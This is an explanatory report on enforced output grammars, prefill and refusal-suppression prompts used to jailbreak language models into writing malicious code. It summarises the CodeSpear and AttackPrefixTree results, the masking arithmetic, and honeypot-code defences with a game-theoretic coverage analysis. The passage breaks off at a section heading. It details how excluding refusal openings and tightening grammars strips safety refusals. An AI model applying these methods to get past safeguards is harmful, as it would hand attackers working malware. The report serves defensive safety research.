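# Output constraints as attacks on language models, and defences that keep a harmless answer available

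## How language models refuse, and how their outputs can be constrained

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. A refusal is usually a sentence or two of prose containing an apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Developers also let users control the form of an answer. A user can ask for a number, one item from a list, or a valid Python program, and software can enforce that format. An English apology is not a valid Python program, so a user who requests malware and allows only Python rules out the usual refusal, even if the request is worded plainly.

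Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that an ordinary description of Python's syntax, with nothing malicious in it, made ten widely used models more likely to return harmful answers. Two terms help explain why. The output space is the set of all texts a model could return to a given request. A constraint is a rule that allows some of those texts and excludes the rest.

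### Tokens and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token. Separate software then samples one token, meaning that it picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the software samples a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

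Suppose the text so far is "The sky is", and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.80, "clear" 0.15, and everything else the remaining 0.05. The software draws "blue", and on the next pass the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.60. The probability of getting exactly "blue." was therefore 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.48. The probability of a longer answer is calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens.

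Because the draw is random, a model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next, so researchers report how often it does each. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment three times and averaged the results. The model only supplies probabilities, and another program uses them to choose the output, so anyone who controls that program can override those probabilities.

Without a constraint, a model's output space contains every sequence of tokens, though nearly all have negligible probability. A refusal is a sequence in that space that training has made likely.

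### How training produces a refusal

A model first learns from a very large body of text, including much that its developer would rather it did not repeat. Further training then makes some of its possible answers more likely and others less likely. Much of this training uses preference pairs, which consist of a request, two answers, and a label for the better answer. In safety training, according to Zhang and colleagues, the better answer is usually a refusal in natural language and the worse one is a harmful answer.

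The older way to use such pairs has two stages. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the labels suggest, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores without letting it drift too far from where it started. That is a lot of machinery, and a bad reward model can spoil the outcome, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the developer can drop the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method goes by its initials, DPO. For a single pair it minimises this quantity:

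$$
-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{R_{\text{better}}}{R_{\text{worse}}}\right)
$$

Here R_better is the probability that the model in training gives the better answer to the request, divided by the probability that a frozen copy made before this training gives it. This ratio measures how much more likely the better answer has become. R_worse is the same ratio for the worse answer. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how close the model is kept to the frozen copy.

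At the start both ratios equal 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the bracket rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each training step raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

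With standard safety pairs, the formula only ranks a refusal above a harmful answer. A harmless program unrelated to the request appears in no pair, so nothing in the training directly places it above the harmful program. This hardly matters as long as the model can refuse, because the refusal takes nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training has implicitly relied on natural language always being available, and they propose adding harmless decoy programs, which they call honeypot code, to the pairs. Developers publish little of their safety data, so outsiders have to test a commercial model to tell how well this description fits it.

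### Ways to restrict an answer

The simplest restriction is an instruction in the prompt, such as "reply in one word" or "return only code".

A user can also write the opening of the reply and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefill. In one example from Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases*, the user asks who Albert Einstein is and fixes the opening as "Well...", and the model continues with a short biography. Groq's *Assistant Message Prefilling* recommends the technique for skipping preambles, enforcing formats and keeping conversations consistent. An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, says it also helps a model stay in character in role-play. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept prefill, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

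Other restrictions cover the whole answer. One is a list of choices, where the reply must be exactly one item on the list. In an example from vLLM's *Structured Outputs*, a model asked to classify the sentiment of a sentence can reply only "positive" or "negative". Another is a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns of characters. An example in XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* requires three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, so the model can reply "ABC-1234" but can't write a sentence.

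JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields. A JSON schema specifies which fields an answer must have and the type of each value. In an example from Google's *Structured outputs*, the model turns a rambling paragraph about cookies into a recipe record with a name, a list of ingredients with quantities, and a list of instructions.

The most general tool is a grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts out of parts. A grammar can describe an entire programming language, or it can be tiny. One vLLM example is a grammar for a toy version of the database language SQL, with two column names, two table names and two numbers. It permits exactly sixteen queries. The accompanying prompt asks for usernames and email addresses from a table of users, but none of those names is in the grammar, so the model has to return one of sixteen queries that do something else. A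 Python grammar excludes a refusal in the same way.

These kinds of restriction overlap. A list of choices is a very small grammar, and OpenAI's software converts every JSON schema into a grammar before using it. Grammars can handle structures nested to any depth, such as matching brackets, but the machinery that usually runs regular expressions cannot in general keep track of them, as OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains.

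Developers constrain a model's output because other programs have to read it. A missing field or a stray comma can crash an application. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the usual problems: JSON that will not parse, missing fields, inconsistent data types, and the error handling and retries that follow. Google recommends schemas for extracting names and dates from text, sorting text into categories, and preparing inputs for tools that an AI agent calls. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists as one benefit that developers no longer need "strongly worded prompts" about formatting.

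These features are now standard. OpenAI has enforced JSON schemas since August 2024. It also lets developers write their own grammar or regular expression for the text a model sends to a tool, and the examples in OpenAI's *Function calling* run on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released schemas in public beta in November 2025 and made them generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Its schemas can contain regular expressions and fixed lists of values. Google's Gemini models also accept schemas, and the cloud host Fireworks AI accepts full grammars. The inference engines vLLM, SGLang, and llama.cpp, which are programs that load and run a model, accept full grammars too. LocalAI relies on llama.cpp for its grammar support, according to its *OpenAI Functions and Tools*.

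### Soft and hard constraints

A constraint stated in the prompt is soft, meaning the model's output may violate it. A hard constraint is one that the software enforces as it picks the tokens, and the model cannot override it. When OpenAI launched its feature for enforcing schemas, it compared results with and without enforcement on a test of complicated schemas. Without enforcement, the older model gpt-4-0613 produced a matching answer less than 40% of the time, while gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a newer model that OpenAI had trained specifically to follow schemas, reached 93%. With enforcement, the newer model reached 100%.

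To enforce an output constraint, the software works out after each token which tokens could validly come next, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The allowed set depends on what the answer already contains. In OpenAI's example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through a field's name. Grammar-constrained decoding uses a grammar as the constraint, so the software permits only tokens from which a valid text can still be completed.

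Raising format compliance from 93% to 100% makes a model more reliable for developers, but it can also remove the model's ability to refuse by breaking the format. Under a soft constraint, a model asked for malware can still apologise, and the user gets a formatting error instead of malware. Under a hard constraint that excludes apologies, the probability of an apology is zero, however strongly training favoured it, unless the service lets refusals bypass the constraint, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for schemas.

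Prefill is a hard constraint only on the opening words, which the model cannot change. The model generates the rest freely, so even if it has to begin with an enthusiastic yes, it can still refuse in its second sentence.

Even a hard constraint governs only the form of the output. OpenAI warns that a valid answer may still contain a wrong value, such as an incorrect step in a calculation. The constraint may also cover only part of the output. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final answer. If such a system makes no exception for refusals, a model could conclude in its reasoning that a request is malicious but be unable to say so in plain English in its answer.

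### Models behind an API and models on the user's own machine

One way to use a model is through an API, a programming interface to the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt and some settings and gets text back. The provider runs the software that picks the tokens, so it decides which constraints to accept. For example, Anthropic rejects schemas that refer to themselves and stops compiling any schema after 180 seconds, and OpenAI may return an error if a grammar is too complex. Both companies present these limits as engineering matters. A provider can also withdraw a feature, log requests, or inspect an answer before sending it.

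Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model with an inference engine such as vLLM or llama.cpp. Users can then apply any constraint the engine supports, and the developer has no influence beyond the training it has already done.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts and supply a grammar, as users of both APIs and downloaded weights can. They also assume that the defender can only train the model and cannot filter requests when people use it. This is true for downloaded weights, but an API provider can choose to filter requests. They justify excluding filters by the delay these add, which a provider might well accept. Someone who holds the weights can also weaken the model's refusals by retraining it on harmful examples, so a constraint is only one of the attacks available.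 A constraint is attractive because it requires no training or clever prompt, only a setting that the engine already has.

### Measuring whether an answer does harm

Experiments in this field mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds the model's output harmful. The judge is normally another language model that follows written instructions on what counts as harmful. This lets researchers grade thousands of outputs without having to read them all.

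ASR can be an imprecise measure for code, because a program may look malicious but do nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a malicious rate (MR), the share of malicious coding requests for which the code does what was requested. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge for both measures, on 182 requests from the test set RMCBench and 320 from another, MalwareBench.

ASR and MR can differ widely. Without any attack, GPT-5 had an ASR of 32% on both MalwareBench and RMCBench, but its MR was 4% on MalwareBench and 26% on RMCBench. ASR is therefore a weak measure of how much working malware a model produced, and it depends on the choice of requests. MR can also be wrong, because the language model that reads a program may misjudge what the program would do if it ran.

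These figures also show that refusal is unreliable even without output constraints. For plain requests, the five models that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves had an average ASR of 55% and an average MR of 37%. The five they reached through APIs averaged 22% and 11%. Any effect of a constraint is in addition to these baseline rates.

The share of attacks that fail, 100% minus the ASR, is not a refusal rate, because a harmless answer that isn't a refusal, such as an irrelevant program, also counts as safe. The distinction matters little without constraints, since a model that avoids harm nearly always does so by refusing. But a hard constraint can exclude refusals, and a harmless answer of another kind may then be the only safe result left. The software keeps drawing tokens even if the model has no way to decline, and standard safety pairs never ranked the answers that remain.

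## How a constraint removes a refusal

### One decoding step under a grammar

Grammar-constrained decoding allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid text. At each step, a parser, a program that checks text against the grammar, identifies these tokens. In a step called masking, the software then sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. It then samples the next token from these probabilities.

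If P(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v, and V is the set of valid tokens, the software picks a valid token with probability

$$
P_G(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in V} P(u)}
$$

and never picks an invalid one. Say the answer so far is the Python fragment "print(", and the model gives a quotation mark 0.5, the name "x" 0.3 and a closing square bracket 0.2. The bracket can't come next in any Python program, so the software removes it and divides the other two by 0.8. The quotation mark now has 0.625 and "x" has 0.375. The prompt and the model's weights stay as they were.

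Zhang and colleagues write the condition for an attack in one line. Let R be the set of refusals that safety training has made likely, and let L(G) be the set of texts that the grammar G allows. The attack needs the two sets to have no member in common:

$$
R \cap L(G) = \varnothing
$$

When that holds, the probability of a refusal from R is exactly zero.

The condition applies to whole texts, and what it excludes depends on how broadly R is defined. Python ignores anything on a line after a hash sign, which programmers use to write comments. A program containing only the comment "# I can't help with this" is therefore valid Python. An ordinary Python grammar excludes every refusal in plain prose but still allows one written as a comment, unless the user forbids comments too.

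### The arithmetic of a small example

A hypothetical model receives a request for malware. Its first token begins a refusal in prose with probability 0.97, code with probability 0.02, and a comment with probability 0.01. Answers that begin with a comment are harmless, while nine in ten of those that begin with code are harmful.

| What the constraint excludes | Refusal | Code | Comment | Harmful answers |
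|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.8% |
| Prose | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 60% |
| Prose and comments | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

Code was twice as likely as a comment before the constraint, and it is still twice as likely afterwards. Rescaling never changes the odds between the tokens that survive. So the share of harmful answers under a constraint depends on only two quantities, the probability H that the unconstrained model gives to harmful answers the constraint allows, and the probability S that it gives to harmless ones the constraint allows:

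$$
\text{harm under the constraint} = \frac{H}{H + S}
$$

With prose excluded, H is 0.018 and S is 0.012, which gives the 60% in the table.

This formula does not include the probability of a refusal. If the developer trains the model harder, that probability might rise from 0.97 to 0.9997, while the probabilities of code and comments fall in proportion, to 0.0002 and 0.0001. In an ordinary safety test, the rate of harmful answers would then fall a hundredfold, from 1.8% to 0.018%, but under the constraint it would still be 60%. To lower the rate under the constraint, training has to reduce H relative to S, which the CodeShield defence does by raising S.

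A user with no hard constraint could get the same answers by asking repeatedly and discarding the refusals. This takes an average of 33 attempts per non-refusal in the first version of the example and about 3,300 in the second. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often repeated sampling gets past a refusal in seven open models. They used a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities and makes rare tokens more common. Of the prompts that a model refused when the software always took the most likely token, between 14.5% and 38% produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Stronger refusal training increases the number of attempts needed, but masking takes a single pass, however rare the remaining answers were before the mask was applied.

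### Masking is only an approximation to conditioning

The formula with H and S describes conditioning on a constraint, which means discarding every complete answer that breaks the constraint and keeping the relative odds of the others. Masking is cruder because it checks at each token only whether a valid completion exists, not how probable that completion is.

Masking and conditioning can give the same string very different probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts all sixteen strings that start with 1, but only one that starts with 0, namely 00000. If a model picks each digit by a fair coin toss, all seventeen valid strings are equally likely, and conditioning gives each a probability of 1/17. Masking allows either digit at the first position, so the software picks 0 half the time. After an initial 0, only zeros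 are valid, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, had earlier tried this grammar on a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when unconstrained. With the grammar enforced it did so only 30% of the time, because any answer that began with 0 had to finish as 00000. They also worked out what a correct procedure would do. It would weight each token by

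$$
P(v) \times c(v)
$$

where c(v) is the probability that the model, running without a constraint from that token on, would go on to complete a valid text. Masking in effect sets c(v) to 1 whenever it is above zero, even if it is one in a billion.

Refusals can run into this problem because "I" is a legal variable name in Python, so a Python grammar lets an answer begin with it. Suppose that all the refusals in the small example begin with "I", that the model would turn that opening into valid Python once in 10,000 times, and that answers opening with code or a comment always end up valid. Conditioning gives "I" a weight of 0.97 × 0.0001, which is about 0.3% of the total weight across all openings. Masking leaves its probability at 97%. At the next token, "cannot" is invalid, since Python does not allow two names side by side, and the software has to choose a token the model gave a very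 low probability, such as an equals sign or a line break. The answer then continues as a program from an opening that the model would almost never have used for one, and it might turn into harmful code or into nonsense. The 60% and 90% in the table are therefore exact only when the grammar rejects the refusal's first token.

The obvious way to sample from the exact conditional distribution is to draw complete answers and reject the invalid ones, but this is far too slow when nearly all of them are invalid. Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm that records which partial answers have failed and lowers its estimates of c(v) accordingly, so that it converges on the right probabilities. This can take thousands of samples, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the probabilities exact by using rejection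 sampling and pruning openings already known to fail. Even so, *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the exact calculation as generally impractical.

None of this work would make a refusal possible again, because conditioning on a set of texts that contains no refusals also gives a refusal a probability of zero. Better sampling might even help an attacker. The corrected algorithm in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* often produced code that was more probable under the model than the code from plain masking, and more probable code is presumably more likely to work.

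### Why refusals are easy to exclude

An attacker who wants to exclude refusals has to know roughly what they look like, which is easy. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Don't Say No* that harmful answers vary widely in content, while refusals are constrained and predictable. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

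Refusals remain fairly predictable in newer open models. When Howard and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 harmful requests, it refused 91, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". They also compiled a list of known refusal openings for each model, adding between 2 and 20 openings learned for that model to a general list. On a larger and more mixed set of prompts, the lists matched about 80% of refusals from Qwen2.5-7B, 90% from Qwen3.8-27B and 97% from Gemma-4-12B. Most of the missed refusals opened with a deflection, pushback or an unlisted wording. They built the lists to protect refusals from random sampling, but an attacker could compile the same lists.

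The openings matter so much because safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of the same model before that training, at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, when the two models made much the same predictions.

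To test this, they first took models with no safety training and prefilled a refusal, so that every answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2-7B base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma-7B base model. The apology reduced harmful answers nearly as much as safety training does, because text that starts with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions. They then prefilled safety-trained models with the opening tokens of harmful answers. As they prefilled more tokens, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

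Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers do not write ones that start out harmful and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training rarely penalises what would follow one. Training therefore does little to change how the model continues a harmful answer.

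A grammar exploits the same gap as prefill but restricts the whole output, not just the opening. After a prefilled opening, the model can still change course, and Qi and colleagues showed that developers can train it to do so with examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. But that refusal is written in prose, which a code grammar excludes at every token, so a model that had learned to recover this way could not do so under the grammar.

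Training that makes harmful text less likely throughout an answer looks more promising. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a method that trains in stages, and measured how far each lowered the probability of the tokens in 200 harmful answers. The staged method's total effect was about three times as large in all three models tested, and it was still 2.7 times as large between the 20th and the 100th token. The staged models also resisted prefill better. In the earlier formula, such training lowers H. It should help under a code grammar only if what the model learns about harmful answers carries over to harmful code, which resistance to prefill does not show.

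The model still seems able to tell that a request is harmful when a constraint stops it from refusing. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. Given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the word "sorry" became the top prediction only at layer 22 or 23 of 28. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar signal deep inside replies. Its method inserts the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at those tokens separated harmful text from harmless text, and the separation became clearer as the answer grew longer. Masking leaves this signal intact but removes the words the model would normally use to express it.

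### Refusal suppression in 2023

A user can also try to rule out refusals with only a prompt. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attack called refusal suppression, in which the prompt combines a harmful request with rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and some words common in refusals from appearing in the answer. These rules are a soft constraint because the model can ignore them.

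*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested a prompt with rules against apologising on 32 harmful requests, with the answers labelled by hand. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 3% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 0% to 16% on Claude v1.3. When the rules were reversed to encourage apologies, neither model gave a harmful answer, so the increase came from the content of the rules and not just the presence of a list of instructions. Style rules had similar effects. Asking the models to avoid long words, which conflicts with the formal tone of a typical refusal, raised the share to 22% on GPT-4 and 25% on Claude.

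Wei and colleagues explain this as a conflict between two kinds of training. Training to follow instructions makes the forbidden words less likely, so the answer tends to begin in some other way. Once it has begun, training on ordinary text makes the model more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. They also identified a second weakness, that a model learns from far more kinds of text than its safety training covers. Their examples included requests for answers in unusual formats such as JSON.

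An enforced code grammar exploits both weaknesses, and the model has to follow it. With the 2023 rules, which were only written in the prompt, GPT-4 still refused 72% of the requests and Claude v1.3 refused 84%.

### An ordinary programming grammar as an attack

Zhang and colleagues call their version CodeSpear. They sent each malicious coding request unchanged and switched on an off-the-shelf Python grammar through the model's existing interface. They ran five open-weight models themselves: Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, Qwen2.5 in two sizes, and LLaMA3-8B. They used APIs to reach five other models: GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, and GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 on Fireworks AI.

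On the local models, the average ASR rose from 54.92% to 81.82%, and on the API models, from 22.00% to 67.39%. The malicious rate, which counts only code that does what the request asked, rose from 36.61% to 54.58% on the local models and from 11.04% to 36.62% on the API models. The table gives the percentages for each model, first for the plain request and then with the grammar.

| Model | RMCBench ASR | RMCBench MR | MalwareBench ASR | MalwareBench MR |
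|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27 → 83 | 23 → 62 | 30 → 83 | 21 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60 → 93 | 46 → 76 | 62 → 91 | 39 → 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 86 | 48 → 63 | 70 → 83 | 39 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 → 81 | 46 → 68 | 53 → 85 | 33 → 55 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 60 → 63 | 36 → 39 | 49 → 70 | 34 → 27 |
| GPT-5 | 32 → 55 | 26 → 44 | 32 → 50 | 4 → 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28 → 53 | 27 → 40 | 23 → 52 | 2 → 21 |
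| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 → 66 | 14 → 32 | 11 → 65 | 1 → 22 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15 → 85 | 13 → 56 | 24 → 80 | 3 → 34 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20 → 86 | 17 → 64 | 20 → 81 | 3 → 35 |

The models that had looked safest mostly showed the largest increases. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 15% to 85% on RMCBench, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had already complied with most requests, had little room to rise. This pattern is expected from the arithmetic of masking, because a low starting rate that comes entirely from refusals offers no protection once they are removed. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reached only around 50%, partly because they often returned a statement that does nothing.

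LLaMA3-8B is the exception. The grammar hardly affected it on RMCBench. On MalwareBench, the judge rated more of its answers harmful, but fewer of them did what the request asked. The distortion that masking causes could explain this, or the model may be worse at writing such programs. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

It is also unclear how much of the overall rise comes from removing refusals. A grammar excludes vague advice and half-finished outlines as well as apologies, and it guarantees that the code will parse, so some of the increase may come from prompts that the model would otherwise have answered harmlessly without refusing. The judge also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 87% on harmfulness and 85% on function. Errors at that rate could easily account for the three-point change in LLaMA3-8B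 on RMCBench, but not for a jump from 20% to 86%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran six other attacks on the same requests. The strongest on the API models was CodeJailbreaker, which disguises a malicious request as a commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a change in code. Its average ASR was 39.95%, compared with 67.39% for the attack using a grammar. A well-known role-play prompt reached only 13.82%, below the 22.00% for the plain requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that elaborate prompts damage the quality of the model's output, which matters a great deal when the attacker needs a working program. Enforcing a grammar does no such damage, since developers adopted it to get better code.

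The grammar's programming language seems to have little effect on the ASR, which was above 70% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a Python, C++ or Java grammar. The ASR clearly does depend on the model, and the ten tested include no Claude or Gemini model, nor any OpenAI model later than GPT-5, released in August 2025. The results are good evidence that the weakness was widespread, but they don't show how often the attack succeeds on the strongest models in use at the end of 2026.

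### Excluding refusals one at a time

A year earlier, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had attacked the same kind of interface in *Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking*. A programming grammar excludes all prose, including refusals that nobody has thought of, whereas their attack, AttackPrefixTree, forbids only certain openings. The model answers, and a second model judges the result. If the result is a refusal, the attack adds its opening to the forbidden list and has the model try again. If the result is harmful, the attack extends it and continues from there. This produces a tree of partial answers, from which the attack selects the branch that the second model rates as most harmful.

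Li and colleagues tested the attack on five older open models: Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama2-13B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. They reported a success rate of 97% to 99% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, although their results table lists one model at 96%. On HarmBench, whose requests are more varied, the rate was 66% to 76%. The attack rarely needed a long list of forbidden openings, which fits with how few openings refusals have. Li and colleagues capped the list at 30 because the software took too long to prepare the constraint beyond that, and the attack still succeeded on nearly all of AdvBench.

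When Zhang and colleagues ran AttackPrefixTree in 2026, it did far worse. Its average attack success rate on the five API models was 27.74%, less than six percentage points above the rate for plain requests. On the five local models, their figures average about 30%, below the 55% for plain requests.

Safer models may not account for all of this, because other things had changed too. AdvBench consists of general harmful requests, most of which a few sentences can satisfy, whereas the 2026 tests used requests for malicious programs. The original attack limited each branch to 200 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues say they followed each paper's own settings. If they kept that limit, it left little room for a program. The two teams also used different judges. Finally, forbidding some openings doesn't force the model to write code. It can still deflect, change the subject or refuse in words not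 yet on the list, none of which a Python grammar would permit.

Li and colleagues also tried their attack on two small reasoning models, the 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1. The attack succeeded every time when they constrained the reasoning that comes before the answer, but only 35% to 44% of the time when they constrained only the final answer. Unconstrained reasoning therefore gave these models some protection against an attack that forbids particular openings. It may give less protection against a grammar that allows only code. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and its ASR still rose to between 50% and 55% under such a grammar.

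## The contest as a game, and what it costs to write a constraint

In tightening, the attacker revises the constraint so that it also excludes the harmless outputs seen so far. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often returned `pass`, a statement that does nothing, under a Python grammar. When Zhang and colleagues removed `pass` from the grammar and reran the test, GPT-5's ASR on RMCBench rose from 55% to 70% and its MR from 44% to 54%. GPT-5-mini's ASR rose from 53% to 64% and its MR from 40% to 45%. On MalwareBench, the MR of both models rose by less than four points.

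The developer could then train the model to give some other harmless program, and the attacker could exclude that one as well. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps work out where this exchange ends. The game below is original to this report, as are the formulas and worked numbers that have no named source.

### The players and their moves

Take one harmful request and divide the output space into two sets. H contains the harmful outputs, and S contains all the rest, including refusals. (In the earlier arithmetic, H and S were probabilities. From here on they are the sets themselves.)

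The developer moves first. Training fixes a policy π, which gives every output a probability, and π(A) is the total probability of the outputs in a set A. The attacker then picks a constraint C, which is the set of outputs that the software will allow. The interface has to be able to express C, and the attacker has to be able to afford it, in skill, time, queries or money. If the software draws an output from π conditioned on C, the chance of harm is

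$$
h(\pi, C) = \frac{\pi(H \cap C)}{\pi(H \cap C) + \pi(S \cap C)}
$$

where H ∩ C means the harmful outputs that C allows. The attacker looks for the affordable C with the highest h. A developer who expects this looks for the policy with the lowest worst case:

$$
\min_{\pi} \; \max_{C \text{ affordable}} \; h(\pi, C)
$$

Masking only approximates this, and the difference can help either side. In the earlier grammar of seventeen binary strings, masking would raise the chance of harm from 6% to 50% if 00000 were the only harmful string, and lower it from 94% to 50% if 00000 were the only harmless one.

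Software may come closer to conditioning in future. *The Parser Already Knows* describes a small add-on that estimates the correct weight for each token from information the parser already has. The add-on cut the average distortion to about a quarter or a fifth of what masking causes, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

### The coverage requirement

Suppose the developer will tolerate a chance of harm of at most ε. Rearranging the formula for h gives a condition that has to hold for every affordable C that admits a harmful output:

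$$
\pi(S \cap C) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\; \pi(H \cap C)
$$

With ε at 1%, the harmless outputs in C need at least 99 times the probability of the harmful ones. This condition applies to each constraint separately, so a prose refusal with a probability of 0.9999 doesn't help under a constraint that excludes prose. Harmless outputs need enough probability under every constraint the attacker is able to write, so "coverage" is a reasonable name for the condition.

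On paper, a developer can often meet it. Say the attacker can afford m different constraints, and each allows at least one harmless output. The developer picks one harmless output from each constraint, shares the probability equally among them, and leaves a total of δ for all harmful outputs. The chance of harm then stays at or below ε under every one of the m constraints if

$$
\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{m\,(1-\varepsilon)}
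$$

For 1,000 constraints and a tolerance of 1%, δ can be about one in 100,000. If a single harmless output satisfies many constraints, the developer needs fewer harmless outputs and δ can be larger. The developer can also keep the ordinary refusal as the most likely output by giving it most of the probability and scaling the rest down by the same factor, because only the ratios within each constraint matter. Producing such a policy by training is much harder than writing it down, because training works from examples and gives only loose control over outputs that the model almost never produces.

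If C lies wholly inside H, no training can prevent harm from a model that has to answer within C, because S ∩ C is empty and h equals 1 for every policy. Safety then depends on something outside the model's answer, such as a way to refuse outside C.

### One template against a thousand

Suppose a model gives harmless outputs a total probability of 0.99 and harmful outputs 0.01, and an attacker can exclude one harmless form at a time without excluding any harmful outputs. In one version, a single harmless template has probability 0.90 and nine other harmless forms have 0.01 each. In another, 1,000 harmless forms have probability 0.00099 each.

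| Forms excluded | Harm with one dominant template | Harm with 1,000 equal structures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 900 | – | 9% |
| 990 | – | 50% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% |

An ordinary safety test would give both models the same score. But a single exclusion raises the first model's harm rate tenfold, while it takes about 910 exclusions to raise the second model's rate as much and 990 to raise it above 50%.

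GPT-5 falls between the two. If every request had drawn the same mix of answers, a rise from 55% to 70% would mean that `pass` made up about 21% of the answers under the ordinary grammar. With `pass` removed, 30% of the outputs were still harmless, so the model could still give other harmless answers.

The attacker doesn't have to exclude the 1,000 harmless structures one at a time. If they all share a feature that the harmful programs lack, such as the same opening line, a single rule against that feature excludes them all and raises harm to 100%. A rule that excludes only 950 of them still raises it to 17%. The model's protection therefore depends on the smallest number of rules the attacker can write that together exclude nearly all the harmless outputs and leave some harmful ones. Counting structures gives only an upper limit on that number, so how well diversity protects a model depends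 on which rules the attacker can write.

Some defences for image classifiers have the same problem. They apply random changes to each image, chosen from an enormous number of possibilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an exponentially large space of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder. An attacker can often find an input that works against a moderate number of those choices and also works against new ones. Similarly, someone who reads a few dozen harmless programs may notice what the other 970 have in common.

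This affects how much we can learn from a test of tightening. Zhang and colleagues let a language model tighten the grammar for up to ten rounds against three models they had trained to give varied honeypot code. The ASR after the last round was below 13% on every model and test set. This result is encouraging if each revision removed many forms. If each round removed only one form out of a thousand, ten rounds would barely change the ASR, even on a model that one well-chosen rule could break.

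### Who moves first

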